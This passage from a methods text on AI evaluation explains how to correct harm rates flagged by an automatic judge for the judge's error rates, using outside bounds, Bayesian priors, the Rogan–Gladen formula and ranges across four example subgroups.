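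Bounds from outside the data, such as those from a validation study on similar prompts, could help more but would be riskier. In the example with 50 gold labels, setting the false alarm rate 5 points too high would lower the estimated harm rate by about 5 points, and this bias would remain even if both sets of labels grew in proportion.

**Priors on the judge's error rates.** A Bayesian model replaces hard bounds with a distribution of plausible values. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) uses such a model to assess automatic judges of question answering. It gives each judge's sensitivity and specificity a flat prior and uses human labels to anchor the model. To allow for human mistakes, it treats one human label of "correct" as a 75% probability that the answer is correct. The model still treats the judges' errors as independent given the truth.

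A tester without human labels has to put more information into the priors. Evans does this for two classifiers and a single dataset, which give three free frequencies for five unknowns. He centres the priors for every sensitivity and specificity on 83% and estimates from 150 items that 29.6% are positive, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. That standard deviation is much too small, since even perfect labels for 150 items would leave one of about 3.7 points.

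Vossler and colleagues use priors both for how good the judges are and for how much their error rates vary between models. They recommend changing the priors to see whether the ranking changes. On three of their five benchmarks, nominal 95% intervals from an ordinary bootstrap contained the true rank of only 37% to 56% of models, while the Bayesian intervals contained it for 74% to 100%. The bootstrap allows for sampling noise but treats the judges' scores as correct.

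In the running example, suppose the tester believes the judge's sensitivity is about 80%, give or take 5 points, and its specificity about 94%, give or take 2. Subgroup H's flagged rate of 48% then corresponds to a true rate of about 57%. Uncertainty about the judge alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 8 points either side, and sampling noise from the 25 prompts widens it to about 28 points either side. Even with unlimited prompts, the interval would still be roughly 8 points either side, because one judge's flagged rate is not enough to determine its error rates.

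**Reporting a range.** The simplest approach is to calculate the true rate for every plausible pair of error rates and report the lowest and highest results. Suppose the tester is confident only that sensitivity lies between 70% and 90% and specificity between 90% and 98%. By the Rogan–Gladen formula, H's true rate is lowest when sensitivity is high and specificity low, and highest in the opposite case:

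$$\frac{0.48+0.90-1}{0.90+0.90-1} = 47.5\%, \qquad \frac{0.48+0.98-1}{0.70+0.98-1} = 67.6\%.$$

This range treats the flagged rate as exact. Applying the same bounds to the 95% interval from the beta-binomial model (25% to 57%) widens the range for H to 19%–81%.

Ranges are also useful for comparing subgroups. Ignoring sampling noise again, the same bounds give:

| Subgroup | Flagged rate | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
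|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20% | 12.5% | 26.5% |
| F | 24% | 17.5% | 32.4% |
| G | 32% | 27.5% | 44.1% |
| H | 48% | 47.5% | 67.6% |

H's range is above G's, so the judge's errors could not reverse their order as long as its error rates stayed within the bounds, even if they differed between the two subgroups. The ranges for F and G overlap, so their order is uncertain unless the judge has the same error rates in both. E's range is just below G's. If specificity could be as low as 80%, as it was for G in the earlier example of differential error, G's true rate could be as low as 17% and might not be higher than E's.
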